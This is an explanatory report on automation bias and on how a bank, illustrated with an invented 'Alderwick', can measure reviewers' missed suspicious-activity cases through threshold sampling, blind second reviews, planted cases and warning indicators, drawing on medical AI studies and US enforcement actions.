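Adding an explanation is the most popular remedy, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* had six radiologists read 200 mammograms in a simulation. When the researchers deliberately made the AI's advice conflict with the evidence, automation bias occurred 36.1% of the time. Highlighting the parts of the image that influenced the AI roughly halved that rate. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no benefit from listing the factors behind the AI's answer, showing similar examples, or doing both.

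The difference may be how easily people can check the explanation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. A radiologist can look at a highlighted spot in a second. A bank reviewer can quickly check "payer incorporated five weeks ago" if the software links to the register entry, but "consistent with the customer's trade" gives the reviewer nothing to check.

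Links to sources can also mislead. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians saw citations with each of the model's answers and judged whether they supported it. When the model was wrong and its citations seemed unsupportive, the physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23. They also accepted correct advice more often with supportive citations, in 77% of cases compared with 34% without them. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

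The format of a language model's reasons matters too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI. Radiologists who saw the list followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw the diagnosis alone. The list's effect is surprising because medical training encourages doctors to consider several diagnoses so that they do not settle on one too soon.

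Step-by-step reasoning helped partly because the answers were better. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases in that format and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

A more active approach is to show reviewers evidence against doubtful recommendations. *From Text to Trust* (2025) used an algorithm to select which language-model analyses people saw while they predicted incomes or reoffending. The algorithm tended to select supporting evidence when the AI was right and contradictory evidence when it was wrong, and people's accuracy improved. Alderwick could do part of this by requiring the AI to state the strongest fact against each recommendation.

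### Confidence scores

A confidence score can direct reviewers to doubtful cases if it is calibrated, meaning that the AI is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. Many scores are not calibrated. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane warns that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

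Even a good confidence score can lead reviewers to miss errors. Suppose 150 of the 200 errors at Alderwick fall among the 1,000 alerts on which the AI is least confident. Reviewers who concentrate on those alerts will find errors in 15% of them, compared with 2% across all alerts. The other 9,000 alerts still contain 50 errors, about one in 180, and their higher confidence scores encourage reviewers to move on.

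There is little direct evidence that such scores reduce automation bias. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, reports on a system, presented in December 2026, that tells radiologists how reliable its reading is. Its use was associated with a sensitivity of 93%, but we can't tell from that figure whether radiologists rejected the advice on the right cases.

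The reviewer's confidence is not a safer guide. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians chose the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested it and 40% when the AI was wrong. They tended to feel more confident when using the AI (P = .058), but their confidence was not related to the AI's accuracy.

### Warnings and forced reasons

Training and general warnings do not fully protect people from being misled by AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians judged six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did. One group received accurate suggestions and the other received suggestions with serious errors inserted.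 The newsletter AI-Rx reports an average score of 84.9% for the first group and about 14 percentage points less for the second. Since every participant had the training, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Reviewers may learn more from practising on the AI's actual mistakes than from a general warning. Before the NHS study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, readers went through 100 cases that showed both the AI's decision and the right answer. Alderwick could build a similar set from closed cases that experienced investigators had rechecked.

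Requiring reviewers to give reasons only when they disagree with the AI can discourage them from correcting its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Many case-management systems could create this problem by letting reviewers accept a recommendation with one click but requiring a paragraph to reject it.

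A better rule requires the same effort whichever way the reviewer decides, and requires it before the recommendation appears. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that making people decide first reduces over-reliance. At Alderwick, the reviewer might have to name the fact that most favours reporting the customer and the document that explains it. For the importer, the reviewer could easily write "new payer" but would then have to find a document explaining who the payer was.

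### When people and AI do better together

A person working with an AI often does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Alderwick's 580 disagreements show why. The AI is right on 440 of them, so someone who always sided with it would settle 76% of them correctly. A person who settles the disagreements improves on the AI only by getting more than 76% right.

Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study accepted the model's correct advice 64% of the time when their own answer was wrong, and kept their own correct answer 65% of the time when the model was wrong. If Alderwick's reviewers did the same, they would leave 157 of their own mistakes uncorrected and abandon 50 right decisions. Adding the 60 mistakes that the reviewers and the AI both make would bring the total to 267 mistakes, compared with 500 for reviewers alone and 200 for the AI alone. Similarly, physicians in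 the study improved from 70.8% to 82.6% accuracy with help, but the model was right on about seven-eighths of the questions that three physicians rated.

Resolving every disagreement correctly would cut Alderwick's errors to 60, so people could still add a good deal. The false prompts in the mammogram study give a small example of readers and an AI doing better together than either did alone. The AI cleared none of those 14 healthy women, yet readers typically cleared more of them with its help than without it. The researchers chose those cases because the AI had got them wrong, so the result doesn't show that the combination was better overall.

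People do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists checked a first opinion from either an AI or another radiologist. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion when it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, probably because its first opinions included more false alarms.

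The largest success comes from using AI to allocate reviewers' work. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI read the mammograms first. Compared with ordinary screening, radiologists had 44% fewer examinations to read, and screening found 29% more cancers with no more false alarms. The trial did not compare this arrangement with AI alone. It suggests that a bank may gain more by using AI to decide where reviewers spend their time than by showing them a recommendation on every case.

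### Loss of skill after months of assistance

A reviewer who relies on AI every day might become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the video. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before it was introduced and 648 from the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

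Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, urges caution. The earlier and later patients differed, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. The average number of adenomas found per examination also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

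In a 2025 letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job while the AI searched for growths. They see this as harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

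One of those colleagues, Yuichi Mori, also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was no better or worse than at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

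The Norwegian trial is stronger because it followed the same doctors through all three phases, although three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Its results are consistent with a small loss of skill among experienced doctors, but probably not with one as large as the Polish study found. The two studies counted different growths and used different AI systems, so it remains unclear how much skill doctors lose, if any.

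Bank reviewers may be at more risk than these doctors in one respect. A doctor using AI still has to guide the instrument through the whole bowel, but a reviewer who receives a finished summary may stop opening the original documents. New reviewers might never learn to build a case from them.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regularly working with the AI switched off and recording performance with and without it separately. Alderwick could have its reviewers handle one alert in 20 from the original documents, with no AI summary or recommendation. If those 500 alerts took 30 minutes each instead of 20, this would add about 83 hours of work a month, less than one reviewer's time.

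## Measuring missed cases with samples, second reviews and planted cases

To compare reviewers' performance with and without AI, Alderwick has to know which of their decisions were wrong, and its ordinary records seldom include that information. Suppose a reviewer closes two alerts, one about a dentist who sold a car and the other about a money launderer who faked a car sale. Both reviews took 25 minutes and both files end with "vehicle sale, consistent with customer profile", so the records don't distinguish the mistake from the correct decision. If the reviewer had wrongly escalated the dentist's alert, someone at the next stage would have looked at it again, but nobody rechecks the launderer's alert because it was closed.

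Some missed cases surface later, when the police ask for a customer's records or another bank sends a warning. A bank should log these cases, but they are a poor measure of what it misses, because the police mostly ask about crimes they already know of. Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that Treasury investigators found Bank of America relying heavily on such inquiries and warnings, rather than on its own systems, to identify suspicious activity.

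To estimate the rest, a bank has to reinvestigate some items or investigate them for the first time. The right procedure for a case depends on the stage at which it was missed.

| Where the case dropped out | What the records contain | How to estimate the misses |
|---|---|---|
| The screen scored it below the threshold | A low score | Below-threshold sample |
| Software auto-closed it | A closed alert | Below-threshold sample, drawn separately |
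| A reviewer closed it | A closed alert with a note | Blind second review; planted cases |
| It never reached the screen | A payment in the bank's ledger | None of these; compare what the bank processes with what it screens |

### Drawing a below-threshold sample

A below-threshold sample is only as good as the list behind it and the investigation that follows. Alderwick could proceed like this.

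1. After the month ends, list every item that the screen did not send to a person. Keep auto-closed alerts on a separate list from payments that never became alerts.
2. Decide what counts as one item. A single $9,000 payment from one of the five cleaning firms would look innocent to anyone, so a customer's activity over a month or a quarter is usually a better unit than a payment.
3. Let a computer pick items at random, and save the list and the random seed so that an auditor can repeat the draw. A manager who picks "a good spread" will pick files that look interesting.
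4. Remove the score, the auto-closing reason and any label that reveals where the file came from, then mix the files into the ordinary queue.
5. Investigate each file as fully as a real alert, including the documents and the other parties.
6. Have a senior investigator confirm every file that a reviewer calls reportable, and report the real ones.

Hiding the score matters because a reviewer who sees "34 out of 100" expects an innocent customer and reads the file accordingly. Mixing the sampled files into the queue matters because someone who opens 300 of them in a row will find almost nothing, and people who find almost nothing start to demand stronger evidence. An ordinary alert lists the rule that produced it, but a sampled file has no such rule, so the blank field would show reviewers which files are sampled. Alderwick could prevent this by removing the rule from some ordinary alerts too.

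The confirmation step keeps false suspicions from inflating the bank's estimate of its missed cases. If 1% of the sampled files are reportable and investigators also wrongly suspect 1% of the innocent ones, the estimate will be about double the true figure. Overlooking reportable files distorts the estimate less. Investigators who recognise only 80% of them would find five where about six exist.

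A missed case found in a sample also has to be handled promptly, without waiting for the quarterly statistics. US banks generally have 30 calendar days to file a SAR after they first detect facts that may justify one, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* against Bank of America.

### What a clean sample proves

Alderwick's software auto-closes 5,000 alerts a month, or 90,000 in 18 months. If the bank investigated a random 300 of these and found nothing reportable, a manager might tell the board that auto-closing is safe.

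If a share *p* of the closures were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be (1 − *p*)^300. For *p* = 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so about one sample in 20 would contain no errors. Statisticians usually use 5% as the cutoff for ruling out a rate. By that standard, if a sample of *n* items contains no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Here that is 1%, or 900 of the 90,000 closed alerts. In the invented figures, 50 of every 5,000 closures are wrong, so Alderwick would have wrongly closed 900 alerts even though its sample contained none of them.

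| Items investigated, none reportable | Rate the sample can't rule out | Wrong closures among 90,000 | Time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 900 | 150 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 270 | 500 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,500 hours |

The number of closures hardly affects how precisely a sample estimates the miss rate. A sample of 300 is about as informative about 9 million closures as about 90,000, although a 1% miss rate would mean 90,000 missed cases instead of 900.

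The estimate is also imprecise when a sample does turn up missed cases. If Alderwick investigates 500 closures and five are reportable, its best estimate is 1%, but the 95% range runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. (Ranges calculated this way include the true rate in at least 95% of samples.) Among 90,000 closures, that is about 300 to 2,100 missed cases. The result is still useful because it almost rules out the possibility that auto-closing is harmless, and the bank can look at what the five files have in common.

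### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Random sampling works tolerably for auto-closed alerts, because one in 100 was closed wrongly, but badly for the 989,605 payments a month that never became alerts, of which only 100 are reportable. A random sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including even one reportable payment. To find one on average, Alderwick would have to investigate about 9,900 payments, which would occupy 41 reviewers for a month.

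The usual solution is stratified sampling, which divides the cases into groups and samples more heavily from those more likely to contain missed cases. Alderwick might take 400 payments from each of three score bands below its threshold of 70.

| Score (Alderwick, invented) | Payments | Sampled | Reportable | Estimated misses in the band | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65–69 | 2,000 | 400 | 8 | 40 | About 17 to 78 |
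| 50–64 | 47,605 | 400 | 0 | 0 | Up to about 360 |
| Below 50 | 940,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 | Up to about 7,000 |

To estimate the total number of missed cases, the bank multiplies the rate in each band by the number of payments in that band and adds the results, which gives 40. Pooling the three samples instead would give a rate of eight in 1,200, or 0.67%, and applying that to all 989,605 payments would give an estimate of 6,600. The pooled estimate is wrong because the analyst deliberately sampled one payment in five from the top band and only one in 2,350 from the bottom band.

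The sample is useful for payments just under the threshold but nearly useless for the rest. Even if reviewers find no missed cases in the sample from the bottom band, the band could still contain thousands, far more than the number of reportable payments at Alderwick. More sampling there would waste reviewers' time. The bank would do better to search the low-scoring payments for particular facts, such as a shared signatory or a teller's referral. This can find real cases, but it can't provide a rate of missed cases for the whole band.

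Auto-closed cases can be grouped for sampling by score, but grouping them by product, customer type or reason for closing is often better, because a fault may affect only one group. At Community Federal Savings Bank, where a second system wrongly auto-closed alerts, a sample for each closing rule would have shown which rules were unreliable.

### Merrill Lynch's cut-off of 20

Merrill Lynch, a US broker owned by Bank of America, had samples of cases below its threshold for years but did not change the threshold. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates brokers, settled a case against the firm in June 2026.

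According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), Merrill relied on its parent's software, Event Processor, which grouped suspicious events from automated monitoring and employees' referrals and gave each group a risk score. A group that scored 20 or more became a case, and nobody investigated the others. A group's score could rise as related events arrived. But if the group had still not become a case when an event in it was 13 months old, that event "retired" without investigation and any newer events formed a new group. Someone whose suspicious transactions were far enough apart could presumably have stayed below 20 indefinitely.

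Bank of America and Merrill regularly sampled the groups below 20 and estimated how many would lead to a SAR if someone investigated them. From at least April 2020, these samples showed high yields for certain groups, in some instances higher than for groups at or above 20. The companies did not lower the threshold until December 2023, more than three and a half years later.

Merrill's unreported activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars. It included large round-dollar transfers, cash that customers appeared to have split up to avoid reporting rules, and transactions by people who had already been the subject of a SAR. A later review of old groups led Merrill to file many reports. Merrill paid a $7.5 million penalty without admitting the findings. It was the firm's third settlement with the SEC over unfiled SARs since 2017.

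The SEC did not publish the yields or the sample sizes, so outsiders cannot work out how many reports a lower threshold would have produced. The bands and categories matter because the finding concerned *certain* groups, and an average over everything below 20 might have looked reassuring.

If the yield is higher below the threshold than above it, the score is ranking those items badly. Suppose Alderwick has 300 cash alerts that score 60 to 69, of which 8% are reportable, and 800 wire-transfer alerts that score 70 to 79, of which 3% are reportable. Each set contains 24 real cases. Reviewers would need 150 hours to read the cash alerts and 400 hours to read the wire alerts, but with a threshold of 70 they receive only the wire alerts. Alderwick could lower the threshold for cash alone, which would add far fewer review hours than lowering it for every type of alert.

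The legal reasoning in the case could discourage banks from sampling. A broker must report what it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect", and the SEC concluded that the samples gave Merrill reason to suspect that some uninvestigated groups were reportable. But avoiding samples for that reason seems unwise. TD and U.S. Bank both cut back their below-threshold testing, and the authorities held it against them. FinCEN also notes that it can prove a wilful violation in a civil case by showing reckless disregard or wilful blindness, without proving that the bank knew it was breaking the law. The safer course is to write down before each sample what result would lead the bank to move the threshold, and who has to move it.

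### What regulators found at Bank of America

The same threshold problem had come up at Merrill's parent, Bank of America. In a December 2024 order, the OCC found that the bank had systemically failed to ensure appropriate thresholds for deciding when alerts should lead to a case investigation, and had devoted too few resources to those investigations. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. U.S. Bank had set its thresholds to suit its staffing, but the OCC did not say that Bank of America had done so.

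The OCC ordered the bank to hire consultants to test the thresholds and to look back for activity the bank should have reported. The look-back had to include cases in which the bank had noticed suspicious activity but failed to justify its decision not to report it. The order therefore covered both thresholds and human decisions, which need different tests because a reviewer can wrongly close a case even when the threshold is perfect.

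Almost two years later, in October 2026, FinCEN assessed $1.2 billion in penalties, including the OCC's own $750 million, as TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration’s Anti-Corruption Priorities* explains. This time the bank admitted the facts, which cover January 2018 to July 2025. It had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026). In a separate sanctions settlement, the Treasury found that poorly calibrated alerts had let some sanctioned people make payments and withdraw money.

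The OCC's October findings go further than its 2024 order on what the bank knew. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports that the bank knew for years that it was not passing potentially suspicious activity to investigators, and was still failing to do so more than a year after the 2024 order. Its AML officer and staff lacked sufficient skills, key people lacked proper training in investigation, and its auditors missed long-standing problems that examiners later found.

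The $5 billion reflects more than the harm from the threshold. The bank also left suspicious transactions uninvestigated for long periods, as Akiva reports, and a gap in its monitoring let through possible trade-based laundering. The bank responded that it had invested billions in compliance and was far along in fixing the problems. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* concludes that banks need in-house investigators with real authority as well as oversight of their monitoring technology. Banks also need skilled investigators to measure missed cases, because reviewers who can't recognise laundering will find none in a below-threshold sample.

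### Reading the same case twice

In a blind second review, another reviewer investigates a case without seeing the first reviewer's decision or notes. Most quality checks in banks are probably not blind, because the checker reads the first reviewer's explanation in the closed file and marks it satisfactory or not.

That check is useful for finding missing documents and vague notes but weak at finding wrong decisions. The first reviewer's explanation influences the checker, much as an AI's recommendation influences a reviewer, and overturning the decision means an awkward conversation with a colleague.

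The usual sample is also too small to reveal much. When Alderwick's reviewers handle all 10,395 alerts themselves and catch 90% of the 400 real cases, they wrongly close 40 out of roughly 10,000. A monthly sample of 200 closures will contain an average of 0.8 wrong ones. If the reviewers' catch rate falls to 70%, the average rises to 2.4. A perfect checker would see the pass rate fall from 99.6% to 98.8%, and a checker who tends to agree with the reviewers might report no change.

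To run a blind review, Alderwick could follow these steps.

1. Pick cases at random from a recent week, including some that the first reviewers escalated. If every file in the second pile were a closure, the second reviewers would know the first decision without seeing it.
2. Restore each file to its state before the first review, with the same documents and no notes. If the AI made a recommendation the first time, decide whether to show it again. With it, the test measures how consistent the process is. Without it, the two readings are more independent.
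3. Give the file to a reviewer of similar experience, under the same time limit, and don't mark it as a test.
4. Send disagreements to a senior investigator who sees both sets of reasons but not which came first.

Neither reviewer can be assumed to be right, so the last step matters. The OCC required something similar in the Bank of America look-back, where the consultant must list every case in which the bank rejected a recommendation to file a report, along with the bank's reasons. A bank that keeps its own list can see whether its staff repeatedly disagree about one type of case.

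Second readings take as long as first ones. If Alderwick reviewed 5% of its alerts a second time, it would need another 260 hours a month, or just over two reviewers.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who both close nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Suppose pairs of Alderwick reviewers read the same 1,000 alerts.

| 1,000 alerts read twice (invented) | Second reviewer reports | Second reviewer closes |
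|---|---|---|
| First reviewer reports | 15 | 9 |
| First reviewer closes | 9 | 967 |

They agree on 982 alerts, or 98.2%. But each reports 24, and if each had picked 24 alerts out of a hat, they would still have agreed on about 95.3%. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.982 − 0.953) / (1 − 0.953), or about 0.62, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The raw counts are more informative than either percentage. At least one reviewer wanted to report 33 of the alerts, and both wanted to report only 15 of those.

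Kappa is hard to compare between queues because it depends on how common reports are. If each reviewer had reported half the alerts, the same 18 disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.96. A bank that compared its fraud and sanctions teams on kappa could easily blame the team with the rarer cases for its lower score.

The same table gives a rough estimate of how many real cases both reviewers missed. The method, called capture–recapture, is one biologists use to count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. The second reviewer reported 15 of the 24 alerts that the first had reported, or 62.5%. If the second reviewer catches 62.5% of all real cases, then the second reviewer's own 24 reports imply about 38 real cases in the pile. Together the reviewers found 33, so they both missed about five.

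This estimate assumes that every report was right and that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. The second assumption is usually false. A well-disguised case is hard for everybody, and colleagues with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the true number of shared misses is probably higher than five. Blind reviews expose carelessness, haste and differences in standards well. But if the file lacks the decisive fact, both reviewers will close it and the bank will count this as agreement.

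### Planting cases with known answers

Planted cases avoid this problem because the bank knows the right answer beforehand. The airport software that projects fictional threats onto bag images works the same way. It records whether the screener responds and then reveals the test.

Planting test cases is harder for a bank than in image screening because each case involves a customer's history. A fictional customer needs months of ordinary payments, an application form, an address and perhaps some invoices. The people writing the case can't add a company to a public register, so a reviewer who looks up a fictional payer will find no such firm. The reviewer will then either recognize the test or flag the case for the wrong reason.

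Planted cases are easier to make from real ones that experienced investigators have rechecked. The bank changes the names, dates and amounts and keeps the structure. Alderwick might turn its furniture importer into a florist. The florist receives $31,000 from a new customer and sends $30,200 abroad the next day, and the invoice in the file lists garden machinery that the shop has never sold. The decisive fact is then in the bank's own documents, so nobody has to fake a register. Few people should have access to the originals, because SARs are confidential.

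Some rules for writing them:

- Two experienced investigators should judge each case separately before anyone uses it. If they disagree, it has no known answer and is no use as a test.
- Plant innocent cases too. Otherwise a reviewer who escalates everything gets a perfect score, and the bank can't calculate d′ or the criterion.
- Vary the crime and the difficulty. A set of obvious cases will produce a high catch rate whatever state the reviewers are in.
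- Check for accidental marks, such as customer numbers out of sequence or six accounts that someone created on the same afternoon.
- Release the cases at irregular times, including late in the day and when the queue is long.

A planted case tests different parts of the process depending on where the bank inserts it. A finished alert placed in the queue tests only the reviewers. Payment records fed in at the start test the screen, the auto-closing software and the reviewers together, which is closer to what a launderer faces. But if those records never reach a reviewer, they don't test the reviewers, so a bank needs both kinds of planted case.

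### Why a quarterly score moves so much

Suppose Alderwick plants 40 reportable cases in a quarter and its reviewers catch 34, or 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 94%. The next quarter they catch 30 of 40, or 75%. That drop could be chance, though it looks like a serious decline and a manager will want to know who is responsible.

The difference between the two quarters may be due to chance. If the team's true catch rate had been 80% in both, chance would produce a gap of four or more cases about a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 85% to 75%, Alderwick would need about 250 planted cases in each quarter. Pooling results over a year also helps. Catching 136 of 160 cases is again a rate of 85%, but with a narrower range of about 79% to 90%. That shows roughly how well the team does, but a year is too long to wait to detect a sudden deterioration.

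Forty cases among 44 reviewers is less than one each, so the score can't identify a weak reviewer. Managers who use it to reward or punish individual reviewers will be acting on chance results.

### Objections to planted cases

The obvious objection to planted cases is the staff time they take. If a realistic case takes four hours to write and half an hour to review, 40 cases take 180 hours a quarter and 250 take 1,125. Most of that time goes into writing, and a bank can reuse a case with different reviewers, at least until reviewers start discussing the cases with each other.

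Reviewers may also resent being tested in secret. Alderwick should tell them that planted cases exist, how it uses the results and that nobody will lose a bonus over a single miss, but keep the timing and content secret. Airports do this openly. Knowing about the tests might make reviewers a little more careful, but if the tests continue, the extra care becomes part of the normal process and the score remains a fair measure of it.

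The damage is greater if reviewers learn to recognise the tests. Suppose they spot ten of the 40 and escalate all ten, then catch 24 of the 30 they think are real. The score is still 34 out of 40, or 85%, but they caught only 80% of the cases they thought were real. To check for this, the bank can occasionally show reviewers a mixture of planted and ordinary files after review and ask them to pick out the tests. If they do much better than guessing, the planted cases need rewriting.

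A planted case must also never lead to a real report or action. A SAR about an invented customer would waste investigators' time at FinCEN and could put a false report in a government database. Alderwick should keep a list of planted cases outside the review system and have the filing software check every report against it before submission. It should also use the list to block letters to customers, account freezes and calls to other banks. Someone also has to remove the cases from the monthly statistics, where they would inflate the yield, and from the data that developers use to retrain the screen.

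The hardest objection to planted cases is that their writers can include only crimes they understand. Tests built from them leave out new laundering methods, so the true catch rate is probably lower than the measured one. Below-threshold samples and blind reviews are less exposed to this problem because they draw on real customer activity.

### Combining the estimates

Each procedure covers one stage, and Alderwick can combine the results. In a month when software auto-closes 5,000 alerts, the screen flags 400 reportable payments. The software closes 50 of them, and the other 350 reach reviewers. If reviewers catch 85% of those, the rate estimated from the planted cases, they report about 298 and miss 52. From the stratified sample, Alderwick estimates that the screen missed another 40 reportable payments just below its threshold.

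| Alderwick, one month (invented) | Reportable payments |
|---|---|
| Reported | 298 |
| Missed by reviewers | 52 |
| Auto-closed | 50 |
| Just below the threshold | 40 |
| Lower scores | 60, but the sample found none |

The bank would conclude from its own measurements that it reports 298 out of 440, or 68%. The real figure is 298 out of 500, or 60%, because the 60 payments with low scores are too thinly spread for the sample to find. The board should therefore treat 68% as a likely upper estimate and note the wide range around each part. The breakdown is still more useful than the total. Reviewers account for about a third of the known misses, so retraining them in response to the 68% would not address the other two-thirds.

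## Choosing and reading warning indicators

Alderwick collects the results of its samples and planted cases over a quarter, so reviewers may have been missing cases for months before the results show a decline. In the meantime, its managers can watch other signs in records the bank already keeps, such as how long reviewers spend on a file and how often they reject the AI's recommendation. Nearly all of these signs can also change for harmless reasons, which a manager should rule out before reacting.

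### Indicators in four groups

Load indicators measure the work that reaches reviewers, behaviour indicators measure how they handle it, and outcome indicators count what happens afterwards. Direct tests count missed cases. The "how early" column is a judgement based on where each indicator falls in the process, since nobody seems to have measured the timing in a bank.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | Failure it may signal | How early | Innocent explanation |
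|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Load* | | | | |
| Alerts per reviewer | Alerts arriving per day ÷ reviewers at work | Too little time per alert | Before review gets worse | The new alerts are simple, or better tools save time |
| Age of backlog | Days the oldest and the median unreviewed alerts have waited | The team can't keep up | Early if reviewers keep their pace, never if they speed up | A few files are waiting for customers' documents |
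| Staff turnover | Reviewers who left in the past year ÷ average number employed | Lost experience and more work for those who stay | Months ahead | Good reviewers won promotion inside the bank |
| *Behaviour* | | | | |
| Spread of decision times | Minutes taken by the fastest tenth, the median and the slowest tenth of reviews | Every file gets the same short look | Within weeks | A batch of near-identical alerts |
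| Decisions too fast to have read the file | Closures below a minimum reading time ÷ all closures | Closing unread files | Within weeks | Duplicates of an alert the reviewer has just investigated |
| Override rate | AI recommendations rejected ÷ recommendations shown | If it falls, reviewers have stopped checking | Within weeks | A better model |
| Escalations by hour of shift | Alerts escalated ÷ alerts reviewed, for each hour | Tiredness, or a stricter standard late in the day | Within a month or two | Reviewers take the worst alerts first |
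| Near-identical written reasons | Closing notes that almost match another note ÷ all closing notes | Pasting instead of investigating | Within weeks | One harmless event set off many alerts |
| *Outcome* | | | | |
| Yield | Investigated items that led to a report ÷ items investigated | More missed cases, or a noisier screen | One to three months late | A lower threshold or new customers |
| Reopened cases | Closed cases that staff later reopen ÷ closed cases | Wrong closures | Months late | New facts arrived after a correct closure |
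| Late reports | SARs filed after the deadline ÷ SARs filed | Delay in investigating or writing | A month or more late | A review of old files turned up old cases |
| Crimes learned of from outside | Police requests and other banks' warnings about activity the bank had not reported | Misses at any stage | Often a year or more late | A police campaign against one kind of crime |
| *Direct tests* | | | | |
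| Missed-case rate from samples | Reportable files found ÷ files sampled, for each group | A bad threshold, bad auto-closing or bad closures | Same quarter | More crime in that group of customers |
| Planted cases caught | Cases caught ÷ cases planted | Reviewers miss what is in the file | Same quarter | This quarter's cases were harder |

Alderwick should calculate these figures separately for each type of alert, because a change in the mix can shift an average by itself. Suppose a name match takes 10 minutes to review and a payment alert takes 35. When name matches make up 20% of the queue, the average is 30 minutes. If they grow to 60%, the average falls to 20 minutes, even though nobody is working faster.

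The spread of decision times matters because a careful reviewer takes much longer over a confusing file than a simple one. When the cervical smear technicians sped up, they examined fewer doubtful slides in full. If reviewers at Alderwick did the same with confusing files, the slowest tenth of reviews might get shorter while the median hardly changed.

To set a minimum reading time, the bank could time three experienced reviewers as they work through a dozen of the simplest alerts, opening every required document, and use the fastest time for a single alert. If that is four minutes, a two-minute closure needs an explanation. A log of which documents the reviewer opened is even better. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends tracking whether people click through to sources, because heavy reliance with little checking can signal a problem even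 when the usual measures look fine.

Outside warnings are too late and too incomplete to be used to calculate a rate, but each can show where the process failed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a log for companies that use AI in research. For each piece of work, the log would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, how serious any defect was, and whether the defect was found during review or only later. Alderwick could likewise record, for each crime it learns about from the police, the stage at which the case was dropped and what the AI had recommended.

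### A dashboard over four quarters

Suppose Alderwick takes on new customers and its alerts more than double in a year, while the number of reviewers stays at 44.

| Alderwick (invented) | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per reviewer per day | 12 | 16 | 21 | 27 |
| Minutes per alert | 30 | 22 | 17 | 13 |
| Agreement with the AI | 88% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Planted cases caught, of 50 | 45 | 43 | 38 | 31 |
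| Backlog at end of quarter | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

A manager who watches only the backlog sees less than a day's work waiting at the end of every quarter, so the team seems to have handled twice the work without any new hires.

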